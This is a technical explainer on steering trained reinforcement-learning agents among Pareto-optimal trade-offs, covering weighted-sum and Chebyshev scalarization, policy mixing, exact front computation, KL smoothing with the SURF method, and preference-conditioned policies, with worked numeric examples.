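# Steering Trained Agents Among Pareto-Optimal Policies After Training

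## Competing objectives and the choice left open after training

In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a numerical reward after each action and, over many attempts, shifts towards the behaviour that earns the highest total. Its rule for choosing actions is called its policy. Most practical tasks have several objectives, which often conflict. Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps a separate reward for each objective. One of its attractions is steering, which means changing a trained agent's trade-off between objectives through an input, a mixing coefficient or a decision rule, without a training run for each new trade-off.

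The field's usual example is a walking robot that should move fast and use little energy. Xu, Tian and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction-Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Robot Control*, built seven simulated robot problems with competing objectives, and researchers still test new methods on versions of them. In one, the Cheetah, the objectives are speed and energy efficiency. At the speed extreme the Cheetah runs as fast as it can, while at the energy extreme it may stand still, as Janwani, Novoseller and colleagues (2026) note of the most efficient policies in such problems in *MO-Playground*.

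An engineer who trains a robot like this in the ordinary way, on one reward, has to choose how to weight the objectives before training starts, say half the speed score plus half the energy score. She can't know what gait those weights will produce. If the result is too sluggish, she changes the weights and trains again. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021), in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, call this process semi-blind, because the engineer stops at the first acceptable policy and never sees the ones she didn't try, some of which may be far better. She also can't reason her way to the right weights. In their example of a power plant, doubling the reward for output need not double the output.

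The right balance can also change while the robot is in use. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a robot for which speed is better when energy is abundant and a careful gait is better when it is scarce, whereas a robot with one fixed weighting uses the same gait in both cases.

### The decision process and its return vector

The standard formal model is the multi-objective Markov decision process, a tuple $\langle S, A, T, \gamma, \mu, \mathbf{R} \rangle$. $S$ is the set of states and $A$ the set of actions. $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $\mu$ gives the probability of starting in each state. The discount factor $\gamma \in [0,1)$ makes later rewards count for less. The model differs from the single-objective one only in $\mathbf{R}$, which yields a vector of $m$ rewards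 at each step, one for each objective, instead of a single number.

A policy $\pi$ therefore has a return vector, the list of expected total rewards it earns:

$$\mathbf{J}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \mathbf{r}_t \,\middle|\, \pi, \mu\right]$$

A hypothetical robot has four possible gaits, each with rewards that stay constant from step to step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, each discounted total is ten times the reward per step.

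| Gait | Reward per step (speed, energy saved) | Return vector |
|---|---|---|
| Standing still | (0, 1.0) | (0, 10) |
| Walk | (0.6, 0.8) | (6, 8) |
| Run | (1.0, 0.2) | (10, 2) |
| Shuffle | (0.5, 0.6) | (5, 6) |

The walk beats the shuffle on both objectives, so someone who cares only about speed and energy has no reason to shuffle. In general, a policy $\pi$ Pareto-dominates a policy $\pi'$ if $J_i(\pi) \geq J_i(\pi')$ for every objective $i$ and $J_i(\pi) > J_i(\pi')$ for at least one. Neither the walk nor the run dominates the other, since each is better on one objective. Any two policies can be ranked by their returns when there is a single objective, but when there are several, many pairs can't be ranked until someone decides which objectives matter more.

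A policy is Pareto-optimal if no available policy dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of return vectors that belong to such policies:

$$\mathcal{F} = \{\mathbf{J}(\pi) : \text{no available } \pi' \text{ dominates } \pi\}$$

If the four gaits are all the robot has, its front is (0, 10), (6, 8) and (10, 2).

The view about what matters more usually takes the form of a preference vector $\mathbf{w} = (w_1, \dots, w_m)$, whose entries are non-negative and sum to one. A scalarization then turns each return vector into one number, and the most common one is the weighted sum:

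$$\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{J}(\pi) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i J_i(\pi)$$

With $\mathbf{w} = (0.5, 0.5)$, standing still scores 5, the walk 7 and the run 6, so the walk is best. With $\mathbf{w} = (0.8, 0.2)$, the scores are 2, 6.4 and 8.4, so the run is best. Standing still is best while speed's weight is below 0.25, the walk is best from there to 0.6, and the run is best above that. An engineer who raises the weight on speed from 0.3 to 0.55 therefore gets the same gait, but raising it from 0.55 to 0.65 switches the robot from the walk to the run. Hayes's power-plant example illustrates this kind of problem, which occurs here with only four policies and no noise.

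Weighted sums are popular for a practical reason. Expectations and sums are linear, so weighting the total returns gives the same answer as weighting the rewards at each step and adding them up. An engineer can feed $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{r}_t$ to any ordinary single-objective algorithm. A curved scalarization generally breaks that equality, and with it many standard methods. (Weighted sums have a cost of their own, since on fronts of some shapes no weight picks out certain points.)

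### A measured curve is not yet a front

One can check dominance by hand for four gaits, but nobody can list all the policies available to a neural network. Researchers instead vary a setting, measure the resulting return vectors, and plot them as a trade-off curve, which might not lie on the Pareto front. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that the true front is unknown in real applications and can be described only relative to a given training procedure, because a better algorithm or better data could push it outwards.

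Researchers often compare curves by hypervolume, the size of the region of objective space that a set of return vectors dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. With (0, 0) as the reference point, the standing, walking and running gaits together dominate an area of 56. Adding the shuffle doesn't change this area, because the region it dominates lies entirely within the walk's.

Hypervolume can show that a set of policies falls short of the Pareto front. In *AMOR*, Alegre, Serifi and colleagues (2025) trained a character controller with seven motion-tracking objectives, sampled 8,192 preference vectors, and found that none of the resulting return vectors dominated another. This is weaker evidence of Pareto optimality than it sounds, because the test compares the controller's policies only with each other, and a policy avoids being dominated by another if it does better on any one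 of the seven objectives. When Janwani and colleagues ran the same method on the simulated Walker, it reached a hypervolume of 3.07 million, while their own method reached 6.48 million. They were testing a competing method on a different task, but the gap shows that the *AMOR* method missed part of the front on the Walker.

### Deciding before training or after

Some researchers doubt that multi-objective methods are necessary. The reward hypothesis of Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, holds that everything we mean by goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single reward. In *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014) ask whether and when people can convert several objectives into one reward. They don't cite the existence of tasks with several objectives as a refutation, since the hypothesis's defenders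 already grant that such tasks exist.

Sometimes the weights on the objectives aren't known in advance. In one example, a public transport system must trade travel time against pollution, and the operator pays for pollution with credits whose market price changes daily. The operator will know the day's weights when it has to pick a plan, but computing a new plan each morning may take too long. It can instead compute in advance a set of plans that includes the best one for every possible price.

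In other cases the weights never become clear. A new train line might make the system more efficient and spoil a beautiful view. One could price the view through the fall in nearby house values, and Roijers and colleagues concede as much. Their objection is that setting weights in advance asks people to weigh hypothetical trade-offs, which can be much harder than choosing among actual alternatives. This seems to me-

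rit more weight than the question of whether a conversion exists in principle, because the person choosing has to live with the outcome and not with the formula.

An engineer who writes a single reward for a reservoir is guessing how the government would rank floods against irrigation, and Hayes and colleagues argue that engineers shouldn't make such guesses when the decision is important. Their evidence that early guesses can worsen performance is modest but concrete. One team trained a controller for a wet clutch on a single reward and got acceptable results. A later team tried several ways of combining engagement time and torque loss, and some of the resulting policies were better than the original ones.

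Choosing after training isn't always worthwhile. If the objectives are combined linearly with known, stable weights, one ordinary training run is enough. Keeping the choice open can also reduce performance. Alegre and colleagues found that a policy trained on one fixed weighting converged faster and earned a higher total reward than their adjustable policy, though they suspect that longer training would narrow the gap.

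### What one run per preference costs

A simple alternative to steering is to train and keep a separate policy for each preference vector. With weights spaced 0.1 apart, that takes 11 runs for two objectives, 66 for three and 8,008 for seven. A coarser grid takes fewer runs but risks missing a switch like the one at 0.6 in the example. Rame and colleagues similarly argue that for large neural networks, small changes in preference can require quite different solutions, so the developer ends up needing practically one network for each preference.

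Hu and Luo (2024), in *PA2D-MORL*, call separate runs over a dense set of weights inefficient and impractical. Storage is also a burden, even for methods that search more efficiently than a grid. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) cites an evolutionary method that stored more than 1,000 neural networks for one robot problem with three objectives.

How much this matters depends on how long a training run takes. Fast simulators can now train a four-legged robot to walk within minutes. At ten minutes a run, the 11 runs for two objectives take under two hours, and an engineer might reasonably skip steering. The 8,008 runs for seven objectives would take about eight weeks. Physical robots add another difficulty, because weights that work in simulation often fail on hardware. Alegre and colleagues spent about one day adjusting weights directly on a two-legged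 robot until it could perform a double pirouette. They compared this with the five days their policy took to train, which somewhat overstates the time saved, since a fixed-weight policy converges faster. Even so, retraining for each adjustment would have taken much longer than a day.

### Three senses of "without retraining"

The phrase covers three arrangements that differ in what someone must build beforehand.

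Developers can train an agent to be steerable from the start. The policy $\pi(a \mid s, \mathbf{w})$ takes the preference vector $\mathbf{w}$ as an input and is trained on many weightings. Alegre and colleagues, for instance, draw a new preference vector at random for every training episode. After training, a user can change the agent's behaviour by changing the vector. This approach requires a long training run, and the developers must know all the objectives before it begins.

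Another approach is to train a separate specialist on each objective and combine the specialists later. Rame and colleagues average the specialists' parameters, $\sum_i \lambda_i \theta_i$, where $\theta_i$ denotes the parameters of specialist $i$ and the mixing coefficients $\lambda_i$ sum to one. Two objectives take two training runs, no matter how many trade-offs the user tries. Other methods combine the specialists' value estimates or output probabilities instead. In either case, adding an objective requires training a new specialist but not retraining the old ones.

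In the most demanding sense of steering after training, someone changes the behaviour of a finished agent without changing its parameters. The agent's makers trained it for one objective and did not plan for steering. *Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (Thakar, Dixit and Tumer, 2026) describes a team that trains a robot for speed and realises only after watching it run that they also want stability.

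Their own remedy fits none of the three senses, though it is easily confused with them. It takes specialists for each objective, along with their recorded experience and their critics (networks that estimate future reward), and trains a new policy to imitate the recorded actions that the critics rate highly under the desired weights. On the simulated Hopper, it needed about 100 samples from the environment, while a rival method needed about 100,000 to reach the same hypervolumes. But every new trade-off requires training a new policy.

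### Terms from language-model training

A language model is an agent in the same formal sense. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the policy is the probability the model assigns to each possible token. Developers first pre-train the model to predict the next token across a large body of text. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further for a narrower purpose, typically first on example answers and then by reinforcement learning.

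There is no formula for a good summary, so the reward in the last stage usually comes from a reward model, a separate model trained to score outputs, most often from human comparisons between pairs of answers. Using several reward models creates several objectives. In one summarization experiment, Rame and colleagues used one reward model for completeness and another for factual accuracy, so each policy has a return vector with two entries.

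Reward models are imperfect, and a language model under strong pressure to raise its score can drift into text that scores well and reads badly. Developers therefore keep a copy of the model from before this stage, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and penalise departures from it. For a prompt $x$ and answer $y$, the usual objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

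The second quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as their probabilities move apart. If the reference model splits its probability evenly between two answers and the fine-tuned model goes to 90 and 10 per cent, the divergence is about 0.37 in natural-log units. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence, so even training with a single reward involves a trade-off between earning more reward and staying close to the reference model.

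Fine-tuning every parameter of a large model takes a lot of compute and memory, so developers often train low-rank adapters instead. The developer freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains a small correction $BA$, and the model uses $W + BA$. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, $B$ might have 8 columns and $A$ 8 rows, which leaves 65,536 numbers to train instead of almost 16.8 million. A developer with several objectives can store one copy of the base model and a small adapter for each specialist model.

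## Which trade-offs a weight can reach

Most steering methods let the user change a preference vector, then rank policies by the weighted sum of their returns. How much control this gives the user depends on the shape of the set of return vectors.

Suppose an agent with two objectives has exactly four deterministic policies, which always take the same action in a given state. Each policy's returns are the same on every run. Let $w$ be the weight on the first objective.

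| Policy | Returns | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 0) | $10w$ |
| B | (7, 6) | $6 + w$ |
| C | (0, 10) | $10 - 10w$ |
| D | (8.2, 3) | $3 + 5.2w$ |

No policy in the table dominates another. C scores highest when $w$ is below 4/11 (about 0.364), B between 4/11 and 2/3, and A above 2/3. As with the robot's gaits, most changes to $w$ don't change which policy scores highest. Across the eleven settings from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, C scores highest at four, B at three and A at four.

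D never has the highest score, because it beats B only when $w$ is above 0.714 and beats A only when $w$ is below 0.625. It comes closest at $w = 2/3$, where it scores 6.47 while A and B tie at 6.67. So A, B and C are supported points and D is unsupported, and a finer grid of weights won't change that. D is the best of the four for a user who needs at least 3 on the second objective and wants as much as possible of the first, but no weight can express that preference.

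### Mixing policies

One way past the problem is to toss a biased coin before each run, and use A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6. The average returns are

$$0.4\,(10, 0) + 0.6\,(7, 6) = (8.2,\ 3.6)$$

which equals D on the first objective and beats it by 0.6 on the second. No single run delivers (8.2, 3.6), since each run gives either (10, 0) or (7, 6). Changing the coin's bias slides the average along the straight line between A and B, and D lies below that line. Whether D is Pareto-optimal therefore depends on whether the available policies include mixtures.

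The coin works for any two policies, so the set of achievable average returns contains the whole line between any two of its points. In other words, it is convex. In a problem with finitely many states and actions it is also a polytope, a bounded shape with flat faces, like a polygon in two dimensions. To see why, describe a policy by how it divides its discounted time among state-action pairs:

$$x(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)$$

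Researchers call this table of shares the occupancy measure. The shares can't be negative, and the time spent in each state has to match the time that flows into it:

$$\sum_a x(s',a) = (1-\gamma)\,\mu(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} T(s,a,s')\,x(s,a) \quad \text{for every state } s'$$

These are finitely many linear conditions, and the shares add up to one, so the tables that satisfy them form a polytope. Each return is a weighted sum of the shares, $J_i = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{s,a} r_i(s,a)\,x(s,a)$. A linear map sends a polytope to a polytope, so the return vectors also form a polytope.

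A corner of such a shape can't have more non-zero entries than there are equations, and there is one equation for each state. If the agent can start in any state, every state needs at least one non-zero entry. Each state therefore has exactly one, so the policy always takes the same action in that state. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) state this result in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* for finitely many states and actions, a discount factor below one, and a positive probability of starting in every state.

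On a polytope, every Pareto-optimal point maximises some weighted sum with all weights positive. So if the agent may randomise, the front has no unsupported points. However, at $w = 2/3$ every mixture of A and B scores 6.67, and a standard solver will usually return A or B. To get a particular mixture, the user has to set the probability of choosing A as well as the weight.

### Tracing the front exactly

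The polytope's local structure also makes its front easier to compute. Li and colleagues prove that the two policies at the ends of any edge take different actions in just one state. They start from the fact that the points on an edge belong to policies that blend the action probabilities of the two end policies. The returns of these blends lie on a straight line if the end policies differ in one state, but if they differ in several, the returns generally follow a curve, which can't be an edge.

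The theorem requires the same conditions as the corner result and holds "almost surely", meaning for all transition probabilities and rewards except a set of measure zero. Many hand-built test problems have deterministic transitions and repeated rewards. Such problems themselves form a set of measure zero, so the theorem alone doesn't settle whether the rule holds for them.

Li and colleagues turn the result into an algorithm:

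1. Pick any weights that are all positive and solve the resulting single-objective problem once. This gives one corner of the front.
2. Evaluate every policy that differs from the current corner in one state, and discard those that another of them dominates.
3. Build the convex hull of the current corner and the survivors, and keep the faces that meet at the current corner.
4. Test which of these faces belong to the front. A face does if some non-negative combination of the outward directions of the facets meeting there is positive in every objective. If a face fails, test its edges and other lower-dimensional parts.
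5. Add the new corners to a queue and repeat until the queue is empty.

The saving is large because, with 8 states and 7 actions, there are about 5.8 million deterministic policies but each has only 48 neighbours. The algorithm visits each corner of the front once if edges on the front connect them all. The lemma meant to prove this connection shows only that every corner on the front has at least one neighbour on the front, so the corners could still form two disconnected groups. A classical result about linear programs with several objectives proves that they are all connected, so the method is still valid.

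Li and colleagues tested the method on problems with three objectives, 5 or 8 states and 5 to 7 actions, and it found every face of the front. They compared it with a brute-force method that builds the hull from all non-dominated deterministic policies, whose running time grew exponentially with the number of actions. They also compared it with Optimistic Linear Support, an older method that repeatedly picks the most promising new weight and solves the problem again. On problems with four objectives, the running time of Optimistic Linear Support rose steeply with even slightly larger state and action spaces.

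Optimistic Linear Support also finds only the corners. This is enough for two objectives, where one can join neighbouring corners with straight lines, but it may not be enough for three. Li and colleagues give an example with 4 states and 3 actions in which one corner is on the front but the flat faces around it are not. Only an edge connects that corner to the rest of the front, and one can't tell which edge from the corners alone.

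All of this requires knowing the transition probabilities and rewards exactly, and Li and colleagues leave unknown environments to future work. The theorem does not cover a walking robot with continuous joint angles. The exact algorithms are still useful for checking approximate methods, because on a small problem they give the true front rather than a measured trade-off curve.

### A sensor that reports too rarely or too often

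*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) extends the geometry to problems that use the average cost per step instead of a discounted total. It assumes finitely many states and actions, and that under every stationary policy the system settles into a single group of states that it keeps revisiting. It proves that the one-state result always holds, not just almost surely, for the polytope of occupancy measures. When different policies tie, two neighbouring return vectors can still come from policies that differ in several states, but a chain of one-state changes connects those policies.

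They also give the exact recipe for landing anywhere on an edge. The agent follows the common policy everywhere and randomises only in the one state $i_0$ where the two end policies disagree. To give the first policy a share $b$ of the long-run mixture, the agent should take its action with probability

$$\alpha = \frac{b\,\nu_1}{b\,\nu_1 + (1-b)\,\nu_2}$$

where $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ are the fractions of time the two policies spend in $i_0$. Suppose the first spends 10 per cent of its time there and the second 30 per cent. An even mixture then needs $\alpha = 0.25$ and not 0.5, because after each choice of the first policy's action the system stays away three times as long.

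Luo and Pappas apply their method to a sensor that tracks an unstable robot arm and reports over a channel that delivers only 30 per cent of its messages. The objectives are to keep the receiver's estimation error low and to transmit rarely. For any penalty $\lambda$ on a transmission, the best policy is to transmit only once the number of steps since the last successful update reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold by one changes the action in one state, so they can trace the whole Pareto front by stepping through thresholds, without solving any decision problems.

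If the error has a weight of 1, one of these thresholds is optimal for every weight on the transmission rate between 108.7 and 178.1. An engineer could raise that weight by about 64 per cent, from the bottom of this range to the top, without changing the policy. If the two weights had to sum to one, the range would be about 0.991 to 0.994, and a grid with steps of 0.01 would miss the policy. The range is so close to 1 because the transmission rate never exceeds 1, while the error varies over a much larger range. Li and colleagues warn that an objective on a large scale can dominate the sum even with a small weight. A reader who doesn't know the units can therefore infer little from a weight of 0.99 about how much the user cares about that objective.

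### A rule that can select D

The other way past the problem in the four-policy example is to change the scalarization. A Chebyshev rule starts from an ideal point $\mathbf{z}$, usually the best value of each objective taken separately, and picks the policy whose largest weighted shortfall from it is smallest:

$$\min_\pi\ \max_i\ w_i\,\bigl(z_i - J_i(\pi)\bigr)$$

The ideal point here is (10, 10). With weights (0.8, 0.2), D falls short of it by 1.8 and 7, which become 1.44 and 1.4 after weighting. Its score is the larger of these, 1.44. A scores 2, B scores 2.4 and C scores 8, so D has the lowest score and is chosen.

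| Policy | Weighted sum selects it when $w$ is | Chebyshev rule selects it when $w$ is |
|---|---|---|
| C | below 0.364 | below 0.286 |
| B | 0.364 to 0.667 | 0.286 to 0.7 |
| D | never | 0.7 to 0.847 |
| A | above 0.667 | above 0.847 |

The difference is geometric. Policies with equal weighted sums lie on a straight line, and a straight line pushed in from outside touches A and B before it can reach the dent where D sits. Points with equal Chebyshev scores form a right angle, whose tip fits into the dent. To select a given Pareto-optimal policy, one can set each weight in proportion to one over its shortfall, as long as no shortfall is zero. For D this gives about (0.795, 0.205). The dial still has flat stretches, but each of the four policies now has a stretch of its own. (A constraint of at least 3 on the second objective would also lead to D.)

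The Chebyshev rule depends only on the largest shortfall, so it gives (8.2, 3) and (8.2, 3.6) the same score, 1.44. Practitioners usually fix this by adding a small weighted-sum term. Like other curved scalarizations, the Chebyshev rule is also incompatible with many standard training methods.

For curved rules, Luo and Pappas prove that if improving any objective always improves the score, the best policy lies on the front, and a mixture of at most $K$ deterministic policies achieves it, where $K$ is the number of objectives. The plain Chebyshev rule fails this condition because of its ties. In the sensor problem, they replaced the fixed penalty per transmission with a penalty that rises steeply around a transmission rate of 0.6, and the best policy lay on an edge, between two thresholds. So a curved preference over averages can make randomising optimal.

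A mixture of A and B also beats D when the Chebyshev rule is applied to averages. Using A with probability 4/9 and B with probability 5/9 gives (8.33, 3.33) and a score of 1.33, which is better than D's 1.44. D is the best choice only if the agent can't mix policies or if the user cares about each run rather than the average.

### Average returns and single runs

One can apply a curved rule to the average return over many runs, which researchers call scalarised expected returns, or score each run and then average the scores, which they call expected scalarised returns. The order makes no difference for a weighted sum, but it does for the Chebyshev rule. If one averages first, the 0.4/0.6 mixture of A and B ties with D at 1.44. If one scores each run first, the mixture gets $0.4 \times 2 + 0.6 \times 2.4 = 2.24$, which is much worse than D.

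Which order is right depends on who experiences the outcomes. A delivery company that cares about fuel use and delays over a year can reasonably look at averages, because good days offset bad ones. The case for averages is even clearer for the sensor, which repeatedly returns to the state where it randomises, so one long run produces the average.

If A and B are treatments, each patient receives only one course, and the second objective is pain relief, the mixture gives 40 per cent of patients no relief, and no patient gets the average of 3.6. If the second objective is a safety margin that must never fall below 3, the mixture violates it in two runs out of five, while D always meets it. Randomising is also hard to defend when an agent decides between people, because two applicants with identical cases could get different answers by chance. An operator can avoid randomising by using A on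 two days out of every five and B on the other three, which gives the same averages, but this doesn't help people who come on the days when A is used.

In the example, runs differ only because of the coin. In most real environments, the outcomes of a deterministic policy also vary between runs, so it can matter whether scoring comes before or after averaging, even when no policies are mixed.

In *Vector Policy Optimization*, Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026) train a language model to write several answers to a prompt in one pass. They draw random weights, score the set by its best answer under each weighting, and average the scores. They call an answer supported if it is the best one for some range of weights, and they prove that an optimal set never needs unsupported answers. In the four-policy example, adding D to a set with A, B and C doesn't raise its score, so training doesn't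 reward the model for writing D. This is harmless for their purpose, because they want varied candidates for a search that ends with a fixed weighted sum. But a user normally reads one answer, not an average of many, and leaving out D would matter to someone who wants that answer to meet a minimum standard on every criterion.

### Smoothing the jumps

The jumps in the dial come from policies that commit fully to whichever action scores highest. Penalising the policy for moving away from a reference policy removes them. With a Kullback-Leibler penalty of strength $\beta$ and a single decision to make, the best policy has a simple form:

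$$\pi_w(a) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{w\,r_1(a) + (1-w)\,r_2(a)}{\beta}\right)$$

If the reference policy gives every action the same probability, this is the same as rewarding the policy's entropy (its randomness). In the table, A to D are four actions with equal reference probabilities, and $\beta = 1$.

| $w$ | Returns without the penalty | Average returns with the penalty |
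|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 10) | (0.13, 9.92) |
| 0.1 | (0, 10) | (0.40, 9.76) |
| 0.3 | (0, 10) | (2.73, 8.26) |
| 0.4 | (7, 6) | (4.98, 6.66) |
| 0.5 | (7, 6) | (6.78, 5.10) |
| 0.6 | (7, 6) | (7.83, 3.84) |
| 1 | (10, 0) | (9.63, 0.65) |

Every change in the weight now changes the result, but the policy loses some reward. At $w = 0.5$ the average is (6.78, 5.10), and B alone beats it on both objectives. The policy also randomises, choosing D about 22 per cent of the time at that setting, so the objections to randomising apply again. A smaller $\beta$ recovers the lost reward but brings back the jumps. At $\beta = 0.1$ and $w = 0.5$, the policy picks B more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

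*SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) shows that the smoothing carries over to full decision problems with finitely many states and actions. If the policy visits every state for at least a minimum share of the time, the penalised problem has exactly one solution for each weight. The solution changes continuously with the weight, and sweeping the weight from 0 to 1 covers the entire front of the penalised returns. A policy on that front can still fall well short of the original front, as B shows.

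Smooth movement isn't even movement. In the table, the step from $w = 0$ to 0.1 moves the average returns by a distance of 0.31, and the step from 0.3 to 0.4 moves them by 2.76, about nine times as far. For a single decision, Jiang and colleagues derive the speed, measured in penalised returns. It works out to

$$v(w) = \frac{1}{\beta}\sqrt{w^2 + (1-w)^2}\ \operatorname{Var}_{\pi_w}(r_1 - r_2)$$

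The variance matters most. A small change in weight has little effect on the outcome when the policy puts nearly all its probability on one action. The effect is much larger when the probability is split between actions that favour different objectives, such as B and C near $w = 0.4$, because the same change then shifts a lot of probability between very different outcomes. In the example, the speed is about 2.4 at $w = 0$ and 28 at $w = 0.4$.

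### Spacing the outcomes evenly

SURF, short for Sampling Uniformly along the Pareto Front, corrects for this by choosing the weights unevenly. If one knows the speed, adding it up from 0 to $w$ gives the distance travelled along the front. Dividing by the total length gives a function $\Phi(w)$, the fraction of the front covered by the time the dial reaches $w$. To place $N + 1$ outcomes at equal distances, one trains at the weights

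$$w_n = \Phi^{-1}(n/N), \qquad n = 0, \dots, N$$

For the average returns in the smoothed example, this gives five evenly spaced outcomes at weights of about 0, 0.31, 0.44, 0.62 and 1.

Since $\Phi$ is usually unknown before training, Jiang and colleagues estimate it as they train. They start with evenly spaced weights and train briefly at each one. Then they measure the distances between neighbouring outcomes, fit a smooth increasing curve to the running total of those distances, and read new weights off the curve. They resume training from the previous policies and repeat the cycle. Each update moves only part of the way towards the new estimate, so that noisy measurements don't shift the weights too much.

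They prove that the error in $\Phi$ shrinks by a constant factor per round, down to a floor of order $1/N^2$. The proof covers two objectives and weighted sums. It assumes that a change of variables makes the problem smooth and strongly convex, that the same constraints bind throughout, that the speed never drops to zero, and that the training between updates is accurate enough. The unsmoothed four-policy problem does not meet these conditions because its speed is zero almost everywhere.

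In the experiments, SURF and evenly spaced weights had the same training budget. The gap ratio is the longest distance between neighbouring outcomes divided by the shortest, so 1 means perfectly even spacing. Hypervolumes are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Number of weights | Gap ratio, even weights | Gap ratio, SURF | Hypervolume, even weights | Hypervolume, SURF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
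| Deep Sea Treasure (treasure against time) | 16 | 17.16 | 1.45 | 0.00183 | 0.00387 |
| Fishwood (fish against wood) | 11 | 1.75 | 1.12 | 0.240 | 0.239 |
| Mountain Car (time against effort) | 6 | 75 ± 97 | 3.75 ± 3.75 | 890 ± 270 | 1,110 ± 230 |
| Reddit summaries (quality against faithfulness) | 6 | 5.89 ± 1.15 | 2.93 ± 5.35 | 3.76 ± 0.31 | 4.03 ± 0.35 |

SURF improves the spacing in every row, but the evidence that it also finds better policies is weaker. The hypervolume doubles on Deep Sea Treasure, because evenly spaced weights left long stretches of the front empty, but it doesn't improve on Fishwood. On the last two tasks, the gains are about the size of the reported spread or smaller.

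The summarization result needs the most caution. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned a small, half-billion-parameter language model, and the plus-or-minus figures describe variation between ten batches of 64 prompts, not between training runs. A gap ratio can't fall below 1, so a spread of 5.35 around a mean of 2.93 suggests that a few batches had very uneven spacing.

Deep Sea Treasure also shows that even spacing alone is weak evidence of good trade-offs. Parameter averaging, the method of Rame and colleagues, had a better gap ratio there than SURF (1.04 versus 1.45), but its points lay off the Pareto front and its hypervolume was only 0.00310.

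SURF with weighted sums spreads outcomes only along the part of the front that weighted sums can reach, so it can't recover a policy like D. Jiang and colleagues report that the same correction improves spacing with a Chebyshev rule on two artificial problems whose fronts have dents. Whether outcomes are evenly spaced also depends on the units. Measuring energy in joules instead of kilojoules changes the distances between outcomes, and therefore the weights that SURF picks. Before using SURF, an engineer has to decide how much of one objective counts as the same distance as a unit of the other, which is part of the judgement that steering was supposed to postpone.

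The correction could also work for a single policy that takes the preference vector as an input. Its developers could measure the outcomes once, estimate $\Phi$, and relabel the settings so that 0.5 means halfway along the measured curve.

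## Policies that take the preference as an input

A preference-conditioned policy has the form $\pi_\theta(a \mid s, \mathbf{w})$, where $\mathbf{w}$ is a vector of preference weights. Developers usually train it by repeatedly drawing a random $\mathbf{w}$, letting the agent act with $\mathbf{w}$ as an input, scoring the result with the same weights, and adjusting the parameters $\theta$ to raise the score. The input and the score must use the same weights, because otherwise the input would carry no information about which behaviour earns reward.

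Over many rounds this loop maximises the expected weighted return,

$$\max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}\sim p}\left[\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{J}\bigl(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\cdot,\mathbf{w})\bigr)\right]$$

where $p$ is the distribution from which the developers draw preferences. If one network could act optimally for every preference at once, $p$ would hardly matter as long as it covered the whole range. Real networks have to compromise, and $p$ then decides whose preferences count. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, prove a small lemma about this, which is easy to see with numbers. Suppose 90 per cent of draws fall in an easy region and 10 per cent in a hard one. One policy scores 6 in the easy region and 2 in the hard one, and another scores 5 and 3. Their averages are 5.6 and 4.8, so training favours the first, although it serves users in the hard region worse.

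The objective also gives the agent only a weak incentive to use the input. With the four policies A to D of the previous section and a weight drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent that always picks the best policy for the weight earns 7.73 on average. An agent that ignores the weight and always plays B earns 6.5, or 84 per cent as much. An agent can therefore look well trained by its average score even if it ignores the weight.

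### Sharing experience between preferences

*A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation* (Yang, Sun and Narasimhan, 2019) introduced envelope Q-learning, an early method for training such agents. Ordinary Q-learning estimates $Q(s,a)$, the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and acts optimally afterwards. After each step, it moves the estimate towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

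With several objectives, the network takes the preference as an input and outputs a vector $\mathbf{Q}(s,a,\mathbf{w})$, with one entry per objective. The simplest extension chooses the best next action for the current preference:

$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{r} + \gamma\,\mathbf{Q}(s', a^*, \mathbf{w}), \qquad a^* = \arg\max_{a}\ \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}(s',a,\mathbf{w})$$

Envelope Q-learning searches over preferences as well as actions:

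$$\mathbf{y} = \mathbf{r} + \gamma\,\mathbf{Q}(s', a^*, \mathbf{w}^*), \qquad (a^*,\mathbf{w}^*) = \arg\max_{a,\,\mathbf{w}'}\ \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{Q}(s',a,\mathbf{w}')$$

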